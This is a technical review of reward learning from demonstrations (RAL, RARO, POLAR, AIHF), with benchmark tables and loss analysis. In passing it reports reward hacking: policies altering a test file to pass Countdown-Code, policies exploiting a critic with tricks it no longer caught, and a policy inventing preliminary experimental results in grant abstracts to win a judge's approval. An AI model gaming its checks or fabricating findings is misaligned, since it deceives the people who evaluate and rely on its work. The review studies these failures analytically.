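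RAL's small leads over the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines and reported each run's best result on the evaluation set. Picking the best of many checkpoints favours longer runs and requires a verifier. The Countdown-Code column gives average reward, which includes 0.2 points for a well-formed but wrong program, so the share of correct solutions is probably a little lower than the figure shown.

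The way GRPO works plausibly explains the chemistry result. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, a verifier gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the policy is right 10% of the time, this happens for 43% of prompts. The judge still gives the eight wrong answers different scores, and if it gives better scores to formulas that are off by only one atom, the policy can improve before it gets any answers right.

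SFT did even better on chemical formulas, with a fraction of the compute. It scored only 0.5% on multiplication, but Bou and colleagues tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off. The models had to write an eight-digit product immediately, while the RAL policy could work it out first, so the gap may reflect the value of reasoning as much as the value of the judge. Demonstrations were enough for formulas, which a model can apparently learn to read off directly.

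The judge's instructions also helped it somewhat. For multiplication, they describe the demonstrations as exact products. For Countdown-Code, they list the rules that a valid solution must follow, and the judge receives only the arithmetic expression and a note on whether the policy changed the test file. The judge therefore didn't have to learn from examples that cheating was unusual or where to look for it. The instructions for chemical formulas contain no such description, so that task is the best evidence that a judge can learn to check answers from demonstrations.

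### RARO: one model in both roles

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) had already trained reasoning models from demonstrations alone in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses a single language model as both the policy and the critic. The critic reads a demonstration and a policy answer side by side, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the demonstration or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets 1 point for a correct choice, 0.55 for a tie and nothing for a mistake, so a tie has the higher expected score whenever the critic is less than 55% sure. The policy gets 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the demonstration and 0.6 for a tie.

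When a question has one right answer, a correct policy answer matches the demonstration, and the critic should declare a tie. If the answers differ, the critic must identify the wrong one. A critic that can't will declare a tie there too, and the policy then gets the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one. On DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, the critic of a 1.5-billion-parameter model settled at about 70% ties, but the trained policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so many of those ties were probably on wrong answers.

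| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat a human poem, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO performed almost as well as training with the verifier on Countdown, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. (This version of Countdown always has the target 24 and involves no test file.) The gap was wider on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. GPT-5 judged the poems, and both the rewards and the poem scores fluctuated during training.

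Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to choose among the policy's own answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Both answers in every match came from the same policy, so the critic could to some extent distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It may have had this ability before training, since the untrained model also improved with the same procedure, from 44.2% to 50.8%.

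Sharing one model between the policy and the critic saves compute. A RARO step took 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, although RARO needed more steps. Sharing a model also gives the critic the same capacity as the policy. Bou and colleagues keep the two models separate so that the judge can be many times larger than the policy, and developers can discard the judge after training.

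### What old outputs add

The best evidence for replay is an ablation in RARO. Without old answers, the critic became highly unstable after about 300 steps, as the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer caught. Eventually the critic called everything a tie and learning stopped. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of SFT. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy almost as much, to 35.9%, again because every verdict became a tie. Making the critic judge single answers gave 36.9%, and removing the tie option gave 38.6%. Using separate models for the policy and the critic gave 39.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

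Researchers disagree on how far back to reach:

| Method | Old outputs among the negatives | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Half | About the last 16 steps |
| Bou and colleagues, grant abstracts | A third | The last 500 steps |
| Cai and colleagues | Half | All of training |

In Ma and colleagues' analysis, old negatives make the learned reward less noisy but shift it away from the ideal reward for the current policy. They reduce the total error only if the variance they remove is greater than the square of the bias they add. The analysis supports a short memory when the policy changes quickly, but the right length depends on the task, and RARO's much longer memory also worked. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new outputs fell and recovered repeatedly while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. The judge could evidently still detect old tricks,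 but Bou and colleagues didn't run the experiment without replay, so replay may not be the reason.

Replay doesn't help if the judge's scores are too similar. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that the pairwise loss can encourage this. Suppose a demonstration scores 0 and two policy answers score 1 and −1. Their average loss is 0.81, but it would be 0.69 if both scored 0. For a given average score, the loss is therefore lowest when the judge gives all the policy's answers the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The argument is weaker when the policy's good answers resemble demonstrations, since the judge then can't score the demonstrations high and those answers low. But the paper reports that in real training runs, the answers to a noticeable share of prompts received nearly equal scores.

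### Why correctness was learnable here

Damani and colleagues also tried a discriminator alone on Countdown-Code, and accuracy barely improved. Their discriminator had three billion parameters. Bou and colleagues' policy reached 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and RARO, with an even smaller critic, raised accuracy on its version of Countdown from 2.0% to 54.4%. A larger judge clearly helps, but size can't explain why Damani and colleagues' discriminator failed while the smaller models succeeded.

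Training length is a more plausible explanation. Damani and colleagues trained for one pass over their data, about 120 steps for Countdown-Code and 170 for bug fixing, including 20 in which only the discriminator trained. Bou and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge took 4,000 steps to overtake the verifier, or about 17 passes over a data set of the same size. If a discriminator learns deeper features only after surface features stop being informative, a short run may end too early. The bug-fixing policy learned to make edits of human size, so training may have stopped just as the surface features became uninformative.

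Damani and colleagues' discriminator also had a harder task on Countdown-Code. It received both complete files without the rest of the policy's response, and 10% of its demonstrations contained cheating. Bou and colleagues discarded every demonstration that failed an automatic check, so a verifier did influence their training data. They also divided rewards by the standard deviation within each group of answers, which Damani and colleagues did not. If seven answers score 0.01 and one scores 0.02, this division reinforces the best answer as strongly as if the scores had been 0.1 and 0.9, but it also amplifies meaningless differences. Without it, a confident discriminator that scored everything near zero would have given Damani and colleagues' policy very little to learn from.

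Answer format probably matters more for bug fixing, because a program's layout and edit size give a judge easy cues, while a product or a formula leaves almost no room for style. Countdown expressions left some room, since many can reach the same target. At the end of training, Bou and colleagues' judges could still tell the policy's expressions from GPT-5.5's, which may reflect differences in style as well as mistakes.

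If the bug-fixing run was too short, several thousand more steps with the same seven-billion-parameter discriminator should raise accuracy. If the discriminator couldn't recognize a correct program, only a larger one, or one that reasons before judging, would help. The DeepMath results suggest that the discriminator's capacity would matter, because RARO fell furthest behind the verifier where checking was hard.

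### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

The remaining experiments have no verifier. Bou and colleagues asked an eight-billion-parameter policy for a plausible research abstract but did not name a field. The 5,000 demonstrations were all medical or biomedical, so the policy could learn the subject only from the judge. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept training alongside the policy, almost all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical. Their variety dipped at first and then returned to about its starting level.

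For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained another policy against a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it each generated abstract next to a real one. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in ecotoxicology rather than biomedicine.

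A judge that keeps training can penalize this repetition, as with the ominous stories in VARL's fiction task, but a frozen judge that sees single abstracts can't. This was not a clean test of freezing, though, because Haiku had also never trained on the demonstrations and its reward was a yes or no instead of a probability. A copy of the 14-billion-parameter judge, trained once and then frozen, would have isolated the effect.

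### Grant abstracts that resemble real ones

In the last experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from their titles alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters, and about 20,000 real abstracts served as demonstrations. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and had to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they chose the real one by mistake. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

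| Writer | Human experts | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same policy before training | 44% | 4% at most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human experts had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field. Their 55% is consistent with guessing, given the margin of error of 9 points, and the rise from 44% could also be chance. The language models' rate rose far more, but they still identified the generated abstract about two times in three, so there were still differences that the experts missed.

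The table doesn't rank the models by quality. The experts recognized abstracts from three frontier models as machine-written more often than those from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, which is surely no better at science. The frontier models had no training on NIH abstracts, and the experts may have recognized their abstracts by a polished but unfamiliar style.

Resemblance to a real abstract is also a poor guide to truth here. For a proposal on treating acute kidney injury, the trained policy wrote that preliminary studies in mice had shown the proposed nanomedicine to work better than a leading drug candidate. The policy had seen only a title and made up the studies. All five language models and most of the experts mistook this abstract for the real one.

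The reward encourages such inventions. Suppose 80% of real abstracts report preliminary findings and 30% of the policy's do. An ideal judge that uses only this feature gives a score of 0.73 to an abstract with findings and 0.22 to one without them. It can't reserve the higher score for real findings, because an invented result and a real one can be word for word the same. A larger judge might detect an implausible result, but it still couldn't determine whether anyone had done the experiment. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, which would at least let the judge compare the abstract with the evidence.

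## POLAR: recognising the source of a text as pretraining for reward models

Each discriminator described so far learned to recognize one set of demonstrations, so a developer with a different target would have to train another. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, instead train one reward model to tell whether two texts come from the same language model, whichever model that is. They call the method POLAR, for Policy Discriminative Learning. Sensitivity to authorship was a fault when a detector of machine-written text supplied the reward, but POLAR trains the reward model for it first and uses human rankings only afterwards.

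A finished POLAR model takes three inputs: a prompt, a reference response and a candidate. Its score expresses how well the candidate matches the reference response, which during reinforcement learning is a demonstration for that prompt. (The reference response has nothing to do with the reference model in the KL penalty.)

### A corpus written by 184 models

To build the pretraining corpus, Dou and colleagues took openings of up to 1,024 tokens from ordinary texts and had language models continue them. For each opening, they drew two models at random. The first wrote two continuations, one as the reference and one as the positive sample, and the second wrote the negative sample. The pool held 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints saved while training InternLM3-8B. The larger reward model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of this text. Only about 1% of the tokens came from chat models,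 so most of the corpus does not resemble an answer to a student's question.

Some models got stuck repeating themselves. Dou and colleagues shortened the loops but kept the tendency visible, because it is characteristic of the model as well as a fault. They also had to sample with enough randomness for the texts to contrast, but not so much that the texts no longer represented their models well.

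### One triple through the loss

Suppose model A writes two letters to the professor, $y_A$ and $y_A'$, both ending with "Kind regards", and model B writes $y_B$, which ends with "Best wishes". With $y_A$ as the reference, the pretraining loss is

$$L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_A,y_A')-r_\phi(x,y_A,y_B)\big)\big].$$

A reward model that scores both candidates equally has a loss of 0.69 on this triple. If it later gives A's second letter −2 and B's letter −5, the gap is 3 and the loss falls to 0.05. The loss would be 3.05 if the two scores were swapped.

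In another triple, one of B's letters may be the reference, and "Best wishes" then earns the higher score. A sign-off therefore has no fixed value. By the same reasoning as for demonstration pairs, the ideal reward for a large pool of overlapping models is approximately

$$r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}},y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})}{m(y\mid x)}+c(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $p(y\mid x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the probability that the unknown author of the reference would also write $y$, $m$ is the average probability over the pool, and $c$ is the same for every candidate.

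Style can still affect the score more than substance does. Suppose half the models in the pool write "Kind regards" in 90% of their letters and the rest in 10%, and that, independently of the sign-off, half give good advice 80% of the time and the rest 50%. If the reference ends with "Kind regards", doing the same raises a candidate's score by 1.52, whereas matching a reference's good advice raises it by only 0.16. If the reference gives bad advice, a candidate with good advice scores 0.27 lower than one with bad advice.

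### Where preference labels enter

The second stage uses 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that company staff ranked by hand. Most prompts came from public preference data sets that already contained two responses, and a strong model such as GPT-4o wrote the third. The loss has the same form as in the first stage, but the top-ranked response is now the reference, the second the positive sample and the third the negative sample. POLAR uses source recognition and preference labels in successive stages rather than in a joint objective.

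In the letter example, this stage should raise the bonus for good advice and shrink the bonus for a matching sign-off, which does little to predict how people rank the second and third letters.

Dou and colleagues present POLAR's 150,000 labels as a small number, which it is compared with the 15 million forum-based pairs used to train WorldPM-72B, a preference reward model from the Qwen team. Their comparison also lists Skywork-Reward-8B as using 40 million labels, but they describe that model as trained on 80,000 pairs, which would mean POLAR used more labels than Skywork.

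### Accuracy on unseen preferences

Dou and colleagues tested the reward models mainly on RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions with ranked responses. POLAR received the top-ranked response as its reference and had to score the second above the third. POLAR-7B, with seven billion parameters, was right 76.3% of the time, and POLAR-1.8B was right 74.0% of the time. Skywork-Reward-27B reached 72.4%, or 70.6% with the reference added to its prompt.

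The largest reported leads over conventional models were in science and technical questions (81.0% against 54.8%) and creative writing (85.5% against 57.9%). Each of these categories appears, from the percentages, to have only about 80 pairs, though the gaps are too wide to be chance alone. The difference in training is a stronger objection to the comparison. POLAR had been trained to use a reference response, here the one people liked best, while the conventional models were given it in their prompts without such training.

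### Policies trained on the reward

Dou and colleagues then trained four policies with PPO on 1.25 million prompts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models wrote the references. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before | SFT on the references | WorldPM-72B reward | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | – | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
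| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

POLAR-7B beat the conventional reward model, WorldPM, on every policy, although WorldPM is ten times its size. The SFT column shows that training on the references as plain demonstrations does not by itself explain the gains.

More than half of Llama's improvement comes from three chat benchmarks on which a language model judges the responses. Such judges may favour the style of the models that wrote the references. On one of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Llama's score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. Its accuracy also rose from 29.8% to 39.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 83.4% to 88.4% on school arithmetic, and these gains are harder to attribute to style.

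Shanghai AI Laboratory, where much of the POLAR team works, later used POLAR-7B as the main reward for open-ended conversation when training a large scientific model (*Intern-S1*, 2025). This shows that the method is practical at scale, but it adds little evidence about how well the method works, because the report does not separate POLAR's effect from those of the other rewards.

### What pretraining adds

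The ablation compares POLAR with two reward models fine-tuned on the same data but without POLAR's pretraining. One of them also used no references, which makes it a conventional preference reward model. The last two columns give InternLM3-8B's average benchmark score after training on each reward. Its score before this training was 56.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy, 1.8B reward | Policy, 7B reward |
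|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| No pretraining | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| No pretraining, no reference | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |

At seven billion parameters, pretraining did not improve accuracy on human preferences, so POLAR's whole advantage there comes from the reference. Pretraining did improve the policy trained with the reward model, by 3.1 points with the small reward model and 2.4 with the large one. This is probably because a policy in training produces kinds of text that are missing from the 150,000 rankings, and the pretraining corpus, written by 184 models, covers more of them.

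That explanation also limits how far the result generalises. The pool contained 78 checkpoints of InternLM3-8B's base model, so the reward model had been trained on a lot of text from models closely related to this policy. The other three policies, or their base versions, were also in the pool. These runs therefore don't show how much pretraining would help with a policy from an unfamiliar family.

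The mismatch between accuracy and usefulness also occurs outside POLAR. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against successive checkpoints of one judge model and found that the most accurate checkpoint does not necessarily produce the best policy.

Larger models recognize sources better, at a predictable rate. Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss as $L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each doubling of $N$ lowers the loss by about 3%. For training compute $C$ the fit is $L=2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%. Both curves fit closely, but they are based on models smaller than the two released ones and describe only the pretraining task. Going from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters raised preference accuracy by 2.3 points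 and the policies' average scores by between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B) and 3.6 points (Llama).

### Differences between models and differences in quality

Dou and colleagues call pretraining "criterion-agnostic" because, they argue, every criterion has an opposite that reverses its ranking. They use the reference and the human rankings to choose between the two. They do not claim that recognizing the author of an excellent reference is enough to rank responses well, as it would be if language models differed mainly in quality.

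In the paper's own test, POLAR-1.8B without fine-tuning ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly when given the best response as its reference. Ranking the candidates by their similarity to the reference, as measured by a standard OpenAI text encoder, was correct for 65.5%. Source recognition is therefore informative about quality, but on this test hardly more so than plain similarity.

Some pairs of models in the pool are probably more informative than others. Two checkpoints from one training run probably have a similar style but differ in competence, whereas chat models from two companies may differ mostly in style. Pretraining on checkpoints alone would show whether pairs of the first kind provide most of the benefit.

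Even an ideal source recognizer ignores differences in quality within one model's output. If model A writes a careful letter and a careless one, pretraining treats them as a match. POLAR therefore has to learn from the human rankings how to rank a single model's responses.

### When a better answer differs from the reference

Dou and colleagues give an example whose prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". When the reference is one short sentence with the correct answer, POLAR-7B gives an exact copy 0.7 and a reworded version −1.3. A correct answer that first spells out the word gets −6.5, and the short sentence with the wrong number gets −9.5. Correctness affects the score, but so does format, since the correct answer that spells out the word scores about 7 points lower than the exact copy.

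On the developers' page for *POLAR-7B-Base*, the reference for the same question spells out the word. With this reference, the response that also spells out the word scores −2.0. The short correct sentence scores −6.7, only 0.4 higher than a response that counts two r's and then concludes that there are three. The reference's format determines which of two correct answers scores higher, and a policy trained on this reward will learn to copy that format.

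On an open-ended prompt asking for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, POLAR-7B scored a completely different joke at −6.9 and a near copy of the reference with wrong plot details at −7.7, so similar wording alone was not enough for the higher score. But the different joke, which Dou and colleagues considered a good answer, scored 7.4 points below an exact copy of the reference.

None of these cases includes a candidate better than the reference. Neither do the fine-tuning data or the preference test, because the reference is always the top-ranked response. In reinforcement learning, candidates will be better than the reference whenever the policy outperforms the model that wrote it. A simple check would be to give POLAR the worst of three responses as its reference and see whether it still ranks the best above the middle one. A reward model that had learned only to measure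 resemblance to the reference would often fail this check.

### Dependence on good references

Every reference in the reinforcement learning runs came from a leading model of the time, so the results show little about references from weaker models. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, varied the source of the references in a related method. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the references, had it compare its own responses while consulting a reference, and trained it on these verdicts with DPO. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks.

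| References from | SFT | SFT, then judging without references | SFT, then judging with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 / 42.2 | 67.5 / 53.8 | 73.1 / 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 / 40.7 | 42.6 / 41.7 | 44.4 / 58.3 |

The weaker references cut the final AlpacaEval score by 29 points, but 25 of those points were already lost after SFT. The final Arena-Hard score barely changed. Poor demonstrations thus did more harm as SFT training examples than as references for scoring. This is encouraging for POLAR, although it relies more heavily on its references than a judge that can also draw on its own knowledge.

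Shi and colleagues also measured how much of a reference's value comes from similarity alone. Averaged over 11 judge models, agreement with human preferences was 73.7% without a reference, 77.7% when the judge had to pick the response closer to the reference, and 79.1% when the judge could use the reference to help assess quality. In training, references clearly helped with code and mathematics, but for one of the two policies they helped less with creative tasks, where good answers can differ widely.

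With DeepSeek-V3's references, this method did about as well as DPO guided by a strong preference reward model. It needed neither new preference labels nor POLAR's pretraining, so for a developer who already has good references, it is worth trying before training a special reward model.

Another way to reward good answers that look different from the reference is to extract requirements from it. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) turns each reference into a checklist that a program can verify, and reports better results than SFT with ten times as much data. Dou and colleagues propose using several references per prompt, which would make any one author's format count for less. In early trials, they found that POLAR could still favour correct responses when the reference answered a different question with a similar line of reasoning.

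## AIHF: demonstrations and preference comparisons in one objective

POLAR first learns to recognize sources, then uses human rankings. A developer who has both demonstrations and preference comparisons can instead fit one reward to both at once. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF).

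The standard pipeline trains the SFT model on demonstrations and the reward model only on comparisons. Li and colleagues argue that the reward model therefore misses what the demonstrations show about people's preferences, and that this matters most when comparisons are scarce.

### What each kind of data adds

Demonstrations show which kinds of responses are good. Zeng, Viano and colleagues describe a demonstration as a choice from all possible responses and a comparison as a choice from two. A demonstration of a polite letter to a professor is therefore evidence against every other letter the demonstrator could have written, including kinds nobody would think to put in a comparison.

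Comparisons are better than demonstrations at showing the reward model where acceptable behaviour ends. Suppose the student missed the deadline through poor planning, and of two equally polite letters, one admits this and the other invents an illness. If the policy rarely invents illnesses, contrasting its letters with honest demonstrations will hardly teach the reward model to penalize the lie. An annotator who prefers the honest letter to the false one teaches this directly. Li and colleagues consider demonstrations alone too imprecise for safety-related tasks, where the line between permissible and impermissible behaviour has to be exact.

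Comparisons are also limited because they don't show what decided the preference. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations to infer this in robot manipulation. For each step of a compared trajectory, the method finds the most similar steps in the demonstrations and gives closer matches more weight.

Early work in games and robotics combined demonstrations with preference comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues did so for Atari games in 2018, and Li and colleagues report that the combination typically did much better than either kind of data alone. For robots, Bıyık and colleagues used demonstrations to form a prior, a rough initial belief about the reward, then refined it with comparisons that the algorithm selected. Their reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based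 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts with demonstrations and studies mathematically how much they help the later learning from comparisons.

### The joint objective

AIHF looks for the reward weights $\phi$ that maximize

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\log\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\mathrm{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

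where $\pi^*_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under the usual KL penalty. The first term is the likelihood used for learning from demonstrations alone. The second is the Bradley–Terry fit to the comparisons, and $w_1\ge 0$ sets how much the demonstrations count relative to it.

If $w_1=0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy. A developer can fit the reward to the comparisons, freeze it, and then train the policy on it, as in the standard pipeline.

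The gradient of the demonstration term is the difference derived earlier for demonstrations alone. For a comparison with reward gap $\delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$, the derivative of $\log\sigma(\delta)$ is $1-\sigma(\delta)$. Together they give

$$\frac{w_1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)+\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{pref}}}\Big[(1-\sigma(\delta))\big(\nabla r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

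Each update raises the reward for demonstrations and preferred responses and lowers it for the policy's own responses and rejected ones. A comparison has less effect on the update once the reward model scores the preferred response far above the rejected one. Demonstrations continue to affect the update until the policy's responses match them in every way the reward model can represent.

The algorithm alternates between training the policy and the reward, as when learning from demonstrations alone, but each reward update also uses a comparison. Li and colleagues leave out the factor $1/\beta$ in this update, which amounts to choosing a different $w_1$. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, so the procedure approaches a stationary point.

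### What the weight controls

Take $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives good advice in half of its letters. A reward with a bonus $w$ for good advice then has an optimal policy that gives good advice with probability $\sigma(w)$. Suppose the demonstrator gives good advice 80% of the time, and annotators choose good advice over bad in 95% of comparisons. The gradient is $w_1(0.8-\sigma(w))+(0.95-\sigma(w))$, which is zero at

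$$\sigma(w)=\frac{0.8\,w_1+0.95}{w_1+1}.$$

The policy gives good advice 95% of the time if $w_1=0$ and 87.5% if $w_1=1$, and the share approaches 80% as $w_1$ grows.

Comparisons can also weaken a source cue. In the earlier example, 95% of demonstrations and 5% of the model's letters end with "Kind regards", and demonstrations alone give that sign-off a bonus of 5.89. Suppose annotators also compare letters that differ only in the sign-off, and they choose each letter half the time because they don't care which sign-off it has. Adding these comparisons lowers the bonus to 2.94 with $w_1=1$ and to 0.36 with $w_1=0.1$. This works only if the compared letters have different sign-offs, because otherwise the data can't show that annotators are indifferent to the sign-off.

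### Adding two rewards or averaging them

Li and colleagues use a small example to explain why separate stages can do worse. Two responses are equally good, so the ideal policy chooses each half the time. The developer has 100 demonstrations, split 50–50, and ten comparisons, which happen to favour the first response 6–4. SFT gives the first response a probability of 50%. The reward model scores it $\log(6/4)=0.41$ higher than the second, and reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$ raises its probability to 60%. AIHF counts every observation equally and gives it a probability of $(50+6)/(100+10)$, or 51%.

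When ten demonstrations split 6–4 between two responses and 100 comparisons split 50–50, SFT gives the more often demonstrated response a probability of 60%. The reward model trained on the comparisons scores the two responses equally, so reinforcement learning leaves that probability at 60%, whereas AIHF again gives 51%.

In this setting, the standard pipeline adds the implicit reward from SFT to the reward from the comparisons, so the noise in each source has its full effect. Tuning the KL penalty fixes this only when the comparisons are scarce, where $\beta=10$ would bring the pipeline to 51% as well. No value of $\beta$ helps when the demonstrations are scarce, because optimizing the reward doesn't change the policy.

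Adding the rewards helps when both sources are right. If 80% of demonstrations and 80% of comparisons favour good advice, the pipeline's policy gives good advice 94% of the time and AIHF's only 80%. Li and colleagues, however, count a policy as correct if it reproduces the mixture of responses that the true reward implies. A developer who just wants the best advice might prefer the pipeline here, or train further on AIHF's reward with a lower $\beta$.

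Another example has 50 possible responses, five of which never occur in the demonstrations. SFT gives these five a probability of zero. KL-regularized reinforcement learning can't raise that probability, however well the five do in comparisons, but AIHF can. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the problem is milder in practice, but SFT can still make a good kind of answer very rare.

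### Two shortcuts

A developer can also combine demonstrations and comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct AIHF adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, so training raises the probability of the demonstrations while fitting the comparisons. Self-Play AIHF pools human comparisons with SPIN's pairs of a demonstration and a policy response, and applies the DPO loss to both. Zeng, Viano and colleagues identify these methods with two other published methods, Regularized Preference Optimization and Self-Play with Adversarial Critic.

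The SFT term fills a gap in DPO, which the paper illustrates with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The only comparison favours the first over the second. Any policy that never gives the second response and sometimes gives the first minimises the DPO loss, even if it almost always gives the third. When the first response is also a demonstration, the SFT term moves all the probability to it.

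### Results with few comparisons

Li and colleagues first trained Pythia models on HH-RLHF, using 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations. The table shows the scores that a public seven-billion-parameter reward model gave the one-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
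| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Halving the number of comparisons lowered the standard pipeline's score by 0.19 points and AIHF's by only 0.02. AIHF with 5,000 comparisons also beat the pipeline with 10,000, and its policy stayed closer to the SFT model.

Some of this lead may come from AIHF refitting its reward while the policy trains, whereas the pipeline's reward is frozen. Testing a reward fitted once to the same demonstrations and comparisons and then frozen would have separated the effect of refitting from that of the extra data. The demonstrations also depended partly on preference labels, since annotators had already picked them over other responses.

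In tests on simulated robots, the demonstrations came from an expert, while the comparisons covered only poor and middling behaviour. On a hopping task, the losing trajectories averaged 2,345 points, the winning ones 3,025 and the demonstrations 3,560. The standard pipeline started from a policy cloned from the demonstrations and failed to improve it, presumably because comparisons among mediocre attempts contain little information about excellent ones. AIHF started from a random policy and ended up performing better than the standard pipeline.

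In a third test, a language model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000 to 3,000 comparisons, AIHF earned more true reward than the pipeline and DPO at almost every distance from the reference model, although it sometimes scored low early in training.

### The seven-billion-parameter models

For the larger experiment, Li and colleagues started from the Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. They used 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Their hardware couldn't run PPO, so they trained the policy with DPO on its own highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

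On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average rose from 59.5% to 63.2% with plain DPO and to 64.8% with AIHF. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from one test, which measures truthfulness. The shortcuts did nearly as well. Self-Play AIHF scored 64.5%, and Direct AIHF, which adds an SFT term to DPO, scored 64.3%, about two thirds of the way from DPO to AIHF. The experiment doesn't show how AIHF compares with the full standard pipeline at this size, because Li and colleagues represented that pipeline with the public model Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers had trained with DPO.

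The table shows the reward models' results on RewardBench. The third row is the demonstration reward model that Zeng, Liu and colleagues later trained from the same starting model.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, implicit reward from DPO | 37% | 55.9% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Comparisons, separate reward model | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
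| Demonstrations only, after two rounds | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Adding demonstrations to the comparisons raised accuracy on reasoning by 7.5 points and changed little else. The demonstration reward model averaged just over a point lower than the preference reward model, but it was 15 points behind on safety. The training procedures differed, so these gaps are rough, but they fit the idea that comparisons help most with boundaries. Even the models trained on comparisons hardly improved on the starting model's 62.2% for safety, perhaps because UltraFeedback's labels concern qualities such as helpfulness and honesty more than refusals.

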